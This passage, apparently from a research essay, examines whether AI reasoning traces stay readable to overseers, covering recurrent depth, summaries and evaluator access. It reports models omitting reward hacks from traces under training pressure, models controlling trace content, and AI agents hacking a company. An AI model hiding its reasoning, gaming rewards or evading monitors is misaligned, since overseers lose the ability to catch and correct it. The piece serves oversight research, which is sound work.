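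These tests show what Astra can do when instructed, but not that it does so unprompted, and OpenAI reports that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than its predecessor. Still, the results weaken one of the reasons for trusting full traces, which was that models had little control over what they wrote in them.

Training can also change what a trace contains. Cheng quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on the trace. The share of reward hacks (ways of gaming the task) that the model left out of its trace rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

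Google's figures support OpenAI's 2024 argument for making the summary presentable and leaving the trace unaltered. But this helps oversight only if some overseer can read the trace.

### Recurrent depth and reasoning that never becomes text

As Hashim explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), a model can do only a limited amount of reasoning in one pass through its layers. With recurrent depth, the model repeats some of its internal processing before it writes the next token, so it can do more reasoning per token.

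In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique in Astra would make the model reveal less of its thinking. Fortune (2026) identified the technique as recurrent depth and noted that it appeals to businesses because it needs less computing power per prompt. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

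Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, was less alarmed, arguing that reusing layers does not by itself suppress the written trace. It adds computation before each token, so a model may need to write fewer steps, but a larger ordinary model would have the same effect. According to Tech Brew, Astra reportedly uses only limited recurrent depth.

OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its trace. But the main concern is how much the model can work out without a trace. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve this ability, as does better text prediction before reinforcement learning. So Raschka is probably right that recurrent depth isn't the only cause, but that doesn't mean recurrent depth is harmless.

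Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to compare architectures by how much step-by-step computation a model can do without putting it into words. It also supports a call for companies to disclose how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow. Roughly, a model with 100 layers can do 100 steps in a row between tokens, or 180 if it runs 40 of those layers three times. Publishing this figure for Astra would show how far it differs from an ordinary larger model, which is unclear from the news reports.

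For readers of summaries, the effect is the same whatever the cause, because a summariser can't report reasoning that the model never wrote down.

OpenAI's 2025 experiments suggest that using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer can keep more of the reasoning in text. At a similar level of ability, the smaller model was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax". The experiments used only one training run for each model size, so the amount of extra computation needed is uncertain. Companies that adopt recurrent depth to save computation may be reluctant to accept this increase.

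### Different access for different readers

Users and overseers don't have to read the same text. A provider could give each group what it needs:

| Reader | What they need to find out | Text that would suit them |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Whether the answer is right and roughly how the model reached it | A summary that keeps corrections and doubts |
| The provider's monitors | Whether the model is cheating, deceiving or exceeding its instructions | The full trace and all actions |
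| Outside evaluators | Whether the provider's claims about its models and monitors are true | Full traces, under rules on confidentiality |
| Incident investigators | What a model did and why | Stored traces and logs |

OpenAI already gives users summaries while its internal monitoring covers Astra's full traces and actions. It runs a similar system on all outside use of Astra that involves tools. Tech Brew reports that investigators also relied on written reasoning to reconstruct how AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

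Access for outside evaluators is patchier. AISI was able to assess Astra's raw reasoning and found it compressed but generally understandable. It also planned to monitor summaries during its cybersecurity tests, but the interface ordinary users have did not return them consistently, and up to 80% were missing on long simulated attacks. AISI warned that this could undermine its monitoring if it continued after release. A missing summary is worse for an overseer than a vague one, and oversight matters most on long tasks in which a model acts by itself.

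Companies also have limited access to each other's models. When OpenAI compared its models' monitorability with that of outside models in 2025, it used only models that gave access to their full traces: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking. Studies that compare monitorability across companies may therefore rely on open or older models, and their findings may not apply to the closed models most people use.

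Asking the model to explain itself only partly makes up for not having its full reasoning trace. OpenAI found that asking follow-up questions, such as whether the model had used a hint, improved monitoring, especially when the model had reasoned little the first time. The questions helped less when the monitor had access only to the model's reply and not to the new trace behind it, so users and evaluators who see only summaries would miss much of the benefit.

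The main objection to wider access is that traces can leak, which raises the same concerns about distillation and privacy as showing them to users. These concerns are reasons to limit who reads the traces and how readers store them, but weaker reasons to exclude a few vetted evaluators, who could work on the provider's own computers and take away only their results.

Evaluators could also check the summariser without reading every trace. The provider would give them a random sample of traces with the summaries its users saw. If they compared 300 pairs and found no serious omissions, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of summaries had one. This would be far stronger evidence than Panfilov and colleagues could get from 33 recovered traces, though the check could still miss a rare but serious omission. The sample would have to come from real use, including long tasks with tools,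 and someone other than the provider would have to choose it.

Even full access to traces may not be enough to oversee future models. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read activations, and it has committed not to accept a decline in monitoring beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models behave well. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, outside evaluators will also need access to activations, or their record will be incomplete, as users' records are now.
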